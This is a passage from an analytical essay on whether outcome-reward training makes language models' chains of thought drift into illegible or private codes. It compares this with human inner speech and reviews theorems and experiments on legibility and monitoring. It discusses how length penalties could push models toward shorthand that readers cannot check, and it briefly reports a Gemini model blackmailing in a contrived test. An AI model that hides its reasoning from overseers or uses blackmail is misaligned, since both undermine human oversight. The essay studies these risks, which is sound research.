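Blocking inner speech can disrupt reasoning less than it disrupts task switching. Gilhooly and colleagues (1993) gave people logic problems of the "all A are B" kind, with the premises in view. Repeating words aloud did not disrupt their reasoning, but producing random numbers did. Producing random numbers presumably took up general attention, which suggests that solving the problems depended much more on attention than on inner speech.

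Brain damage provides a stronger test, because it can remove language for years. In 2005 Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language, who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion." They could still do arithmetic, including problems where the order of the numbers or the position of brackets changed the answer. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines cases like these with brain scans, which show that the brain's language areas respond little, if at all, while people do arithmetic or logic.

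This is good evidence that an adult can carry out a structured calculation without functioning language. It doesn't show that anyone could have learned to calculate that way, since the men had language when they went to school. They also worked from written problems, so they could rely on the page for some of what they needed to remember. The studies did not test whether someone can follow a long series of steps with neither words nor paper, which would be a closer match for a model that isn't allowed to write.

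### The phonological loop

In one influential account of human memory, inner speech plays a role very similar to that of the chain of thought in a transformer. The psychologists Baddeley and Hitch proposed in 1974 that working memory has several parts. One of them, later known as the phonological loop, holds the sounds of words for a couple of seconds before they fade, and silently repeating the words refreshes them. People use it when they repeat a phone number to themselves until they can write it down.

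In 1975, Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan found that people could recall roughly as many words as they could say in two seconds, so they remembered more short words than long ones. When people had to keep talking while reading the list, short words lost their advantage. This is what one would expect if people remembered the words by silently repeating them.

In both the phonological loop and the chain of thought, the words produced at one step become input for the next. "Optional commentary" is therefore a poor description of human inner speech. When Emerson and Miyake's participants silently reminded themselves to subtract next, the words were part of how they did the task. The pressure to shorten also has a human counterpart, since a two-second loop holds more words when they are short.

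The remaining difference is that people have more alternatives to inner speech than a standard transformer has to its chain of thought. Baddeley and Hitch's account also includes a store for images and locations, so a person can track a ball by picturing it, without saying "three, four, four, two". Signals in the brain also travel back to earlier stages of processing, with or without words. Someone who can't talk silently therefore loses one useful store but keeps these other resources, while a standard transformer that can't write out intermediate steps is limited to the sequential computation its layers can do.

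The contrast is weaker in practice, because most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down the steps, even if their brains could in principle. For problems of that length, written working is a better human comparison for the chain of thought than inner speech is. Like written working, the chain of thought stays in place, while the phonological loop holds only a few items and has to keep repeating them.

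### What necessity does to drift

Its role as memory limits how much content a chain of thought can lose. If a problem is beyond a model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can solve without writing, a chain that omits essential intermediate results will lead to wrong answers, and outcome rewards will not favour it. Human inner speech can shrink to a fragment or disappear while the thinking continues in another form, so on hard problems the analogy would lead us to expect too much shortening.

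The theorems also imply a minimum length. Li and colleagues show that a chain adds no real power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A chain of $\log_2 n$ yes-or-no tokens has only $n$ possible contents, so a fixed-depth network could try them all at once and keep the one that fits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that when a single layer applies a function repeatedly to one of $n$ possible values, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$, so quadrupling $n$ doubles the minimum. These results rule out compressing every chain to almost nothing, though neither gives a usable figure for a commercial model.

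They don't restrict which words the model uses. A model could track the ball just as well by writing "lamp, fish, fish, spoon" instead of "3, 4, 4, 2", as long as it used the words consistently. In Li and colleagues' proof, each written token is the output of one gate, so the chain is a string of ones and zeros that a reader couldn't interpret without the circuit diagram. A model that has to write information down may therefore write it in a form that only the model can read.

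Using the chain of thought as working memory doesn't by itself push a model towards a private code. "Lamp" is no better than "3" as a memory aid, and a model that learned numerals from people has no reason to replace them. A length penalty, however, gives the model a reason to write less. On a list of 60 swaps, the four-layer model can write down the position after every swap or only after every fifteenth, and the penalty favours the second. The four numbers it writes would keep their ordinary meanings, but a reader would have to work through 15 swaps to check each one. Models with more layers can leave longer gaps. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps in this way.

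A stronger penalty could also change what words mean. Suppose a model has to track seven balls, each in a separate row of five cups. There are $5^7 = 78{,}125$ possible combinations of positions, so a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens has enough to give each combination its own. One apparently random word could then represent seven numbers. The model might never learn such a code in training, and the habits it learned from human text would make that harder. But a model under pressure to be brief would benefit from the code, whereas a person would first have to memorise 78,125 arbitrary meanings.

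In principle, a model could switch from such a code back to plain numbers, because seven plain numbers hold the same information as the one strange word. But this would make the chain seven times as long, so a developer who kept the length penalty would be training the model to return to the code.

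## The case that outcome rewards drive drift

A model's need for working memory does not determine which words it uses. Outcome rewards might, because they reinforce whatever text came before a right answer, including words that did not help produce it. Sullivan and Koller have proved that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, and they found some drift in small models they trained. But their measure of drift also rises when a model merely becomes consistent, so the proofs show less about readability than they first appear to.

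### How the reward reaches each word

The method that compared R1-Zero's attempts within each group is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and an attempt's score, in standard deviations from the group's average, is its advantage. Suppose four attempts at the question about Sarah's shopping earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) defines it, is also 0.5. The advantages are

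$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1 \ \text{ for each correct attempt}, \qquad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1 \ \text{ for each wrong one}.$$

Training has to turn this score for a whole attempt into changes to single words, and it does so by multiplying. For every token in the attempt, the software calculates which small change to the network would make that token more likely at that point in the text. It then multiplies the change by the attempt's advantage. A positive advantage therefore makes the token more likely in its context, as *DRACO* (2026) explains, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full update adds up these products:

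$$\text{update}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t} c_{i,t}\,\nabla \ln q_{i,t}.$$

Here $q_{i,t}$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\nabla \ln q_{i,t}$ is the change to the network that would raise it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) calls the multiplier $c_{i,t}$ that token's credit. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the reward depends only on the outcome, every token's credit is the attempt's advantage. They point out that filler gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

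Now suppose the word "marinade" turns up in both correct attempts and in one of the wrong ones.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Contains "marinade" | Push on "marinade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| B | 16 | 1 | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| C | 14 | 0 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| D | 20 | 0 | −1 | No | 0 |

The pushes add up to +1, so training makes "marinade" more likely, although it has nothing to do with the price of notebooks.

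If all four attempts had written the same text up to that point, the total would be exactly +1 however rare the word was. Writing a word raises its score in the model's output in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and writing a different word lowers it in proportion to $p$. With $w_i = 1$ for attempts that contain the word and 0 for the others, the total push is

$$\sum_i A_i\,(w_i - p) = \sum_i A_i w_i - p\sum_i A_i.$$

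Mishra and colleagues show that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the last term is zero, which leaves 1 + 1 − 1. Real attempts usually differ before the word appears, and then the pushes combine only to the extent that the network treats the different contexts alike.

The formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so differences in length can skew the total further. If attempt C were four times as long as A and B, its penalty would count a quarter as much, and the pushes would add up to about +1.75.

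### How useless words spread

If "marinade" had appeared in one correct attempt and one wrong one, the pushes would have cancelled out. Over many groups, a word that is equally common in correct and wrong attempts gains nothing on average, so equal credit alone doesn't fill a chain of thought with useless words. A useless word spreads only if it is more common in correct attempts, either because it tends to follow good reasoning or by luck.

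1a3orn imagines a model that happens to repeat a word after a stretch of good reasoning. The attempt succeeds, so training strengthens both the reasoning and the repetition, and the model is likely to repeat the word the next time it reasons that way. 1a3orn calls such a habit a spandrel, evolutionary biologists' term for a by-product of traits that natural selection favoured. Spandrels are one of six causes 1a3orn proposes for strange chains of thought.

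Luck can have the same effect, because small leads tend to grow. The research group Geodesic illustrates this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where a very simple learner chooses between two actions that earn the same reward and one that earns less. Suppose a model solves a problem using a stray word in 30% of attempts, solves it without the word in 20%, and fails in the other half. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. In Geodesic's model, each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 with the word and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 without it, so both scores rise, but the score for using the word rises more.

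Geodesic proves that, for very small training steps, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good options keeps growing as long as a worse option remains. When the two start out equally likely, the first few samples can determine which one comes to dominate, and small batches and large steps make this more likely. But the group warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

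Meta has reported something similar in a real system, its open coding model CWM. In a passage Bronson Schoen quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's typology, Meta writes that gibberish usually earned lower rewards and faded early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later, once some attempts containing it had succeeded. The early fading suggests that outcome rewards also remove nonsense that gets in the way of right answers.

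*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post by Caleb Biddulph, extends the argument from stray words to whole chains of thought. Biddulph's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following an unstated rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When it was forced to answer immediately, its decisions still matched the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. Much of the decision therefore didn't depend on the written reasoning. Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, but the written reasoning may also have helped the model decide.

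The same series of experiments offers more direct evidence that training strengthens whatever tends to accompany correct decisions. Some of the rules depended on the applicant's income. When using income had tended to accompany correct decisions before training, training made the model mention it more often. Another rule approved only people with negative net income, so the natural way of reasoning about income led to wrong decisions. Training then made the model less likely to mention income, even though the rule depended on it.

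One commenter objected that a penalty on length would get rid of most useless text, and Biddulph largely agreed. Spandrels should therefore be most common where length isn't penalized, although a length penalty also adds pressure towards dense shorthand. Some methods also give tokens unequal credit. Dense rewards give more credit to steps that seem to improve the chance of success, and *DRACO* gives each step its own advantage. Such methods should produce fewer spandrels, but they wouldn't keep words to their ordinary meanings, because a useful step gets as much credit in a private code as in plain English.

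Researchers are starting to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for identifying which training pressures make a given trait more common. The framework might help distinguish words that spread because they are useful from words that happen to accompany useful reasoning.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller ask how far wording could move under each kind of training. Their measure of drift, a quantity known as KL divergence, grows as human-like text becomes less probable for the model. Suppose people answer some question with one of two equally common sentences, while a model writes one of them 99% of the time and the other 1%. The divergence is

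$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

The figure would be 6.21 if the model wrote the rarer sentence once in a million times, and infinite if the model never wrote it. The measure therefore rises when a model stops writing texts that humans write.

Theorem 1 is about outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as any sequence of models $\pi_0, \ldots, \pi_n$ in which the expected reward, meaning the average probability of a correct answer, never falls. For any starting model $\pi_0$,

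$$\sup_{\pi_0,\ldots,\pi_n} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty,$$

where "sup" stands for the upper limit over all such runs. However much drift someone names, some run exceeds it without losing any reward.

The proof constructs a run like this by blending the starting model with a second model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. After $n$ steps, the second model's share of the blend is $1 - 1/(n+1)$, which is half after one step and 99% after 99 steps. The reward keeps rising because the second model is always right, and human-like chains become steadily rarer.

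Theorem 2 covers supervised fine-tuning, where the wording of the chain counts. For each example, the model pays a cost of $-\ln \pi(z, y \mid x)$, which grows without limit as the probability of the example's text approaches zero. In any run where the average cost never rises, there is a finite number $\gamma$ such that

$$\sup_{\pi_0,\ldots,\pi_n} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma.$$

A model that copies examples can't drift away from their style. Sullivan and Koller assume that any text people might write has at least a small chance of appearing among the examples, so staying close to the examples also limits how far the model's writing can move from human writing.

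Theorem 3 concerns the cost of limiting drift. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of all models whose drift is at most $\epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ be a model's expected reward. For every $\epsilon$ there is a larger number $\delta$ for which

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\delta)} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} \mathcal{R}(\pi).$$

Whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and a model that never gives those answers has infinite drift by definition.

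### Why consistency counts as drift

Theorem 1 shows that outcome rewards permit drift, but not that drift happens. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and add that a particular fine-tuned model could drift further than a particular model trained on outcomes. The blended models in the proof are also very different from models produced by real training, which changes a network in small steps from its starting point.

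The measure itself is a bigger problem. Suppose the proof of Theorem 1 used the chain people are most likely to write instead of the least likely one. The model would end up always writing one clear, natural sentence before the right answer, but its drift would still go to infinity because it would no longer write any of the other sentences people use. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and otherwise wrote exactly as people do would have a drift of only about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. By this measure, it would be closer to human language than the model that wrote one ordinary sentence 99% of the time.

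Theorem 3 has the same weakness. Suppose 90% of people answer Sarah's question with 16 and 10% with 14. A model might write the reasoning for each answer as people do, but give the wrong answer, 14, only 1% of the time. Its drift is then 0.14. If its error rate falls to one in a million, its drift rises to 1.06, even though the wording of its chains for each answer hasn't changed. The theorem is correct, but the drift that a higher reward requires in this example is only a matter of making fewer mistakes than people.

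Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the change could be entirely in the answers, but consider a problem so hard that human chains of thought about it nearly always lead to wrong answers. A model that solves it must either write chains that people rarely write or attach right answers to reasoning that doesn't support them. In the second case, the text has lost its ordinary meaning. But a chain that people rarely write can still be easy to read. An expert can usually follow the first correct solution to an old problem, even though it is new to everyone.

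Theorem 2 also offers limited reassurance, because its bound $\gamma$ grows with the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the examples contain it. If people write something one time in a hundred but the examples contain it one time in a billion, the ratio is ten million, and a bound that large rules out very little.

The bound also depends on who wrote the examples, and developers often have another model write them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the examples removed these traits, but dropping the prompts did not. If odd wording passes between models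 in a similar way, fine-tuning a new model on an older model's drifted chains may copy the drift.

The theorems do identify a real difference between the two kinds of training, since only copying puts a price on abandoning the examples' wording.

### Thirty training runs

To test whether outcome rewards cause drift in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Google's gemma-3-1b-pt and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. They trained each model five times with outcome rewards and five times by fine-tuning it on GSM8K's written solutions, for a total of 30 runs.

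They then tested legibility by having three other models guess each answer from part of the chain of thought. The table shows the difference between chains from models trained with outcome rewards and chains from fine-tuned models. A negative number means the outcome-reward chains were harder to follow. Each figure summarizes a curve across the ten points where the chains were cut off, so −0.24 does not mean 24% fewer correct guesses.

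| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting the first answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after outcome rewards | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Same, with accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference in mutual legibility | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Same, with accuracy matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

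Outcome rewards produced less legible chains than fine-tuning in Llama and Gemma, but made almost no difference in Qwen. To check whether mathematical accuracy explained these results, Sullivan and Koller also compared copies of the models saved at points in training where their accuracy was similar, and found almost the same differences in legibility.

The drift in Sullivan and Koller's models was mild, and they accept that it falls well short of the worst found in frontier models. In one problem, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy has made 20 more than Lily, and the model must find their combined total. After training with outcome rewards, Gemma wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to get 120. The answer is right, so the whole chain would earn full reward, including the false claim that Lily has 100 friends. A reader can see what went wrong here, but not in the "marinade"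 passages from o3.

The experiment compares two kinds of training, but Sullivan and Koller give no legibility scores for the untrained models, so the gap could mean that outcome rewards made the chains harder to follow or that copying tidy solutions made them easier. The choice of readers may also have widened the gap. All three were instruction-tuned models, which were probably trained on many GSM8K-style solutions and may continue chains in that style most easily.

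The figures for mutual legibility come from a second test, in which the other four runs of the same model and training method did the guessing. For both Llama and Gemma, the runs trained with outcome rewards were harder for one another to follow than the fine-tuned runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same tasks might be a poor monitor of a drifted one. Part of the gap is expected, because fine-tuned runs that copy the same solutions should end up writing alike. The readers also differed between the two groups, and a model that is better at mathematics is probably better at guessing where a calculation is heading. But matching for accuracy did not change the direction of any of the three differences.

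Near-identical training runs can also end up far apart. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using the model's own score of 0 to 9 for each answer as the reward. No two runs ended up exactly the same, and the results ranged from claims of human-like feelings to incoherent strings of hyphenated words. A self-awarded score constrains a model's text much less than the correct answer to a problem does, so this experiment probably overstates how far ordinary outcome rewards would drive runs apart.

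### Why new problems may bring new wording

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen escaped drift because it could already do the task. Before training, its first answer was right on 61% of the problems, but it often carried on and made up further questions. The scoring used only the last answer, which was right 20% of the time. Learning to stop after its first answer could therefore account for about two-thirds of its rise from 20% to 79%. Llama and Gemma had no such hidden ability and had to learn something new.

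Sullivan and Koller connect this to earlier research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that change a model as little as possible. On a familiar task, training therefore draws out what the model can already do, in the language it already uses. An unfamiliar task requires new behaviour, and they argue that new ways of writing tend to appear along with it because the reward doesn't constrain the wording. If they are right, drift should be greatest on problems just beyond current models' abilities, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

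Very hard problems should cause less drift. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Before training, Gemma's final answer was right only about 1% of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, about 53% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success. Sullivan and Koller suggest that this is why Gemma drifted less than Llama.

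Three models are a very small sample for testing this explanation. Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining data, and either difference might explain its result. A better test would be to train copies of one model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks of similar difficulty, and measure legibility before and after training.

### How people learn from success

Success shapes human habits too, including useless ones. 1a3orn gives the example of an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. The athlete doesn't know why the games went well, and so credits the socks along with everything else. Someone who solves a problem after silently saying "right, okay" could make a habit of the phrase in the same way.

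The athlete can still wonder how socks could affect a score, or play a practice match without them. GRPO has no step for reasoning about causes, and a word's effect is tested only when some attempts happen to leave it out. Rewards also change people's brains, but as far as anyone knows, they don't retroactively adjust every word in a silent sentence by the same amount.

People also use the language of their inner speech to talk to each other. Someone who began to call any running total "the notebook" would confuse a shopkeeper, and would have to drop the new meaning or keep it separate from the ordinary one. Shared languages still change, and 1a3orn points out that the language of people isolated on an island for four centuries would probably shift even if the changes brought no advantage. But the islanders would share those changes, and children would still have to understand their parents.

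Words can shift in meaning even when they are used to communicate. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 study in which Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models through games that required them to communicate about particular objects, and the meanings of words still shifted. Players that learn together can settle on a new meaning, whereas one person can't easily get a whole community to adopt a private usage.

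Models also communicate with people in their final answers, but this hasn't always kept their reasoning readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1 often wrote illegible reasoning before a clear response, while Claude models were much more legible in the same tests, so illegible reasoning is not inevitable. People might also keep a private language separate from their public one, which would support the analogy with inner speech. But they have less opportunity to do so, because a friend or teacher can ask at any moment what they are thinking, and the reply has to make sense. This contrast is plausible, but it relies more on everyday examples than on experiments, since nobody can record inner speech and watch its words change.

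### What this implies for speed

Outcome rewards have far more opportunities to change a model's language than practice has to change a person's. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A person who solved one problem a minute for eight hours every day would need about 570 years to make that many. The number of attempts doesn't show how much a model drifts, because training favors odd wording only if it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. If it is, training can strengthen it within weeks.

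Drift should slow down on any problem the model masters, because once all its attempts succeed, the advantages are zero and the problem no longer changes the model. Any odd wording also stays, since training on that problem doesn't push the model back towards ordinary English. Developers can restart drift by moving to harder problems, where Sullivan and Koller expect new wording to appear. A person whose private shorthand confuses a colleague may hear about it the same day, but an outcome reward discourages strange wording only if the wording makes right answers less likely.

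Some training methods include a restraint that the three theorems leave out. Mishra and colleagues note that the full version of GRPO also penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting version. The penalty keeps the chain of thought close to wording that the model learned earlier, much of it from people.

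## The case that imitation of human text limits drift

Outcome rewards don't dictate a model's wording, but the model has already learned human vocabulary and grammar from pretraining and, according to 1a3orn, human shorthand. If that is right, some of what looks like a new language in chains of thought is shorthand that people already use, and reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing human ways of writing.

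### Shorthand that saves nothing

Many people expect models to invent a compressed language that lets them solve harder problems in fewer tokens than they would need in English. In *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, 1a3orn looks for signs of this in DeepSeek's V3.2. In each test problem, the model must work out the order of several events, named after animals, from a list of constraints. These puzzles are easy to generate in endless variety, so the model has almost certainly never seen a particular one before, but they require only a narrow kind of reasoning.

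V3.2's chains do get harder to read as they go on. They open in nearly complete sentences, but later they drop verbs, use fewer forms of "to be", and omit the spaces after commas in lists. Chinese words such as 至少 ("at least") also appear in English sentences. The pressure to be brief was strong enough to hold back performance. DeepSeek's report on the model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), says that performance improved further without the length constraint.

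A code that arose from this pressure should save tokens, but V3.2's abbreviations often don't. In one chain, the model cut animal names to two letters. A token vocabulary has single entries for common words, so "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Ct" take the same number, as do "Bird" and "Bd". A later passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. Dropping letters from these words saves effort only for someone who writes letter by letter, as people do, so the abbreviations make sense as an imitation of human notes but not as compression.

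A mistake in one chain's Chinese also suggests a human source. The chain contained 也不知到, which is meaningless, where 也不知道 ("don't know either") would have made sense. The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. People often type Chinese by spelling the sound in Latin letters and choosing a character from a list, so they can easily choose the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the error from people typing in a hurry.

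This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but it rests on three extra tokens in one passage, which add only about 3% to its length. Dropping "is" saves a token, so the length penalty may have encouraged the missing verbs even if it had nothing to do with "Dg". A word's origin also doesn't settle what it now means. In the comments, 1a3orn accepted that language could drift without becoming more or less efficient, and that the post doesn't argue against this possibility.

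### Notations and languages

1a3orn also asks whether anyone has invented a language to solve a problem that wasn't about language. Lojban's inventors designed it to be less ambiguous than natural languages, yet it has played no part in important scientific discoveries. When people need something new, they usually invent a notation, as they did for calculus, and keep writing ordinary sentences around it. Models could also write much more densely without leaving English, since a good essay contains far more information for its length than a typical chain of thought.

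One commenter replied that people have invented mathematical, logical and programming languages and use them to solve problems unrelated to language. These are counterexamples, although programmers still choose English words for their variables and comments.

A stronger reply is that languages usually change without anyone designing the change, as when Latin became French. Another commenter argued that drift comes even more easily to a model, because training changes how it represents tokens as a side effect of whatever else it is learning. 1a3orn answered that thinking changes people's internal language too, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison of speakers to bushes clipped into the same outer shape although their twigs grow differently inside. The comparison also supports the case for drift, because listeners keep a speaker's language close to their own, whereas an outcome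 reward applies only to the model's answer.

Caleb Biddulph agreed with 1a3orn about the shorthand but thought o3's repeated "disclaim" and "illusions" were different, because they are neither efficient nor recognisably human. 1a3orn sees them as a flaw that better training would remove, since useless tokens cost money.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new language. 1a3orn thinks bored nine-year-olds could invent more in five minutes than a new sense of "watchers". Bronson Schoen replied that nobody expects a language to appear from nothing, and that the issue is semantic drift. The DeepSeek examples are strong evidence against an invented code, but they provide little evidence about semantic drift, which can happen without any new words.

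### Why reinforcement learning stays near its start

Developers can choose examples for supervised fine-tuning that differ as much as they like from what the model would normally write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the attempts, so training can reinforce only text that it already had some chance of producing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this keeps a model close to where it started.

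Suppose a model answers the question about Sarah's shopping correctly in full sentences 50% of the time, correctly in clipped notes 30% of the time, and wrongly the other 20%. Discarding the wrong attempts leaves 62.5% full sentences and 37.5% clipped notes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to be right every time, this filtered mixture is the closest to the starting model as measured by KL divergence. If $p$ is the starting model, $q$ the filtered mixture and $Z$ the starting model's chance of a right answer, the distance is

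$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{Z} = \ln\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.22.$$

A model that always answered correctly in clipped notes would be $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ away. One that always answered correctly in a private code that the starting model wrote once in a million attempts would be about 13.8 away. All three would earn full reward. Under some simplifying conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues extend the result to policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Models also tend to reason poorly in unfamiliar encodings such as ciphers, so a private code would usually start at a disadvantage.

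Real training may not preserve the proportions. In Geodesic's toy model, the more common of two equally good options became even more common. But at the start of training, the more common wording is usually the more human one, so this effect should also favor ordinary language at first.

To test their argument, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The reward depended only on whether the output was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. As reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on a new task, its scores on unrelated tests barely changed, while fine-tuned models lost much of their earlier ability. On the science questions, models trained on their own attempts stayed closer to the starting model whether or not the method penalised wrong answers, which suggests that the source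 of the training text limits drift, rather than the penalty.

These results are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's theorems, despite seeming to contradict their conclusion that fine-tuning limits drift and outcome rewards don't. Fine-tuning keeps a model close to its examples, which may be far from its starting point. The theorem about outcome rewards describes how far a model could go, while *RL's Razor* describes where a model learning from its own samples tends to go. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not readability, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

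### What survives from pretraining

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about wording. They trained small models from scratch on several sets of mathematics problems with solutions in recognisable formats. Two sets used different styles of computer code and a third used natural language, so the researchers could tell which solutions a model was imitating before and after reinforcement learning.

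The models quickly settled on one format from pretraining and nearly stopped using the others. With all three sets in the mixture, a 150-million-parameter model converged on the simpler code, while a billion-parameter model converged on natural language, although that had been its least common format. This is mildly encouraging for legibility, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the format that worked best. In one experiment, a model wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other before reinforcement learning, then settled on the rarer one, which worked better. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead and became less accurate. Pretraining supplied the options in every case, but reinforcement learning could still favor a less readable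 format over a readable one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked whether a base model would plausibly have written what its successor wrote after reinforcement learning. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A perplexity of 2 is like a coin toss for every token. For a sequence of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ written in response to a problem $x$, it is

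$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Big).$$

The base model assigned the trained model's solutions perplexities in the lower part of the range it assigned to its own solutions, so reinforcement learning had produced text that the base model was already quite likely to generate. This is the right kind of evidence for the argument, but it covers only two competition problems and one pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

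Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had mostly made the base models' existing solutions more frequent, and had made some rare ones disappear.

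Even the best-known sign of new behaviour seems to have been inherited. While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek noticed an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider its earlier steps, often with words such as "wait". *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) counted keywords for this kind of reflection in another model and found that it already used them before reinforcement learning, which then made them more common.

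### Where the pull fails

This protection should weaken on problems the starting model rarely solves. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, then $\ln(1/Z)$, the distance to the closest model that always succeeds, is about 13.8, as far away as the model with the private code. On problems this hard, reinforcement learning can't produce a model that always succeeds and stays close to the starting model.

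Training can still succeed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tape. The researchers invented a programming syntax for the solutions, so the syntax couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Before training, the model failed every puzzle in all 128 attempts. Ordinary outcome rewards didn't improve the model, because every attempt in a group earned zero.

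The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 steps, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for roughly 450 more steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all the puzzles. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a method Liu and colleagues used to extend a model's abilities on letter puzzles that its base model did badly on.

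These results show that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its initial abilities, but they concern procedures, not wording. The robot puzzles specified the syntax of the answer. If new procedures bring new wording, as Sullivan and Koller suspect, the pull towards human language will be weakest on the problems where models learn the most.

Developers can also get past the starting model's limits by giving it text to copy. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem in a mathematics set. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the share they could solve by 0.5 percentage points on average, while a curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. In each of the curriculum's three rounds, the researchers chose 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it to copy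 a teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Because the curriculum also chose problems of suitable difficulty, the gain can't be attributed to the copied solutions alone.

### How a model's imitation differs from a child's

On Vygotsky's account, a child's inner speech begins with other people's words, as a model's chain of thought does, so this origin alone doesn't distinguish them. Children and models differ in what they copy and in whether they keep taking part in conversation.

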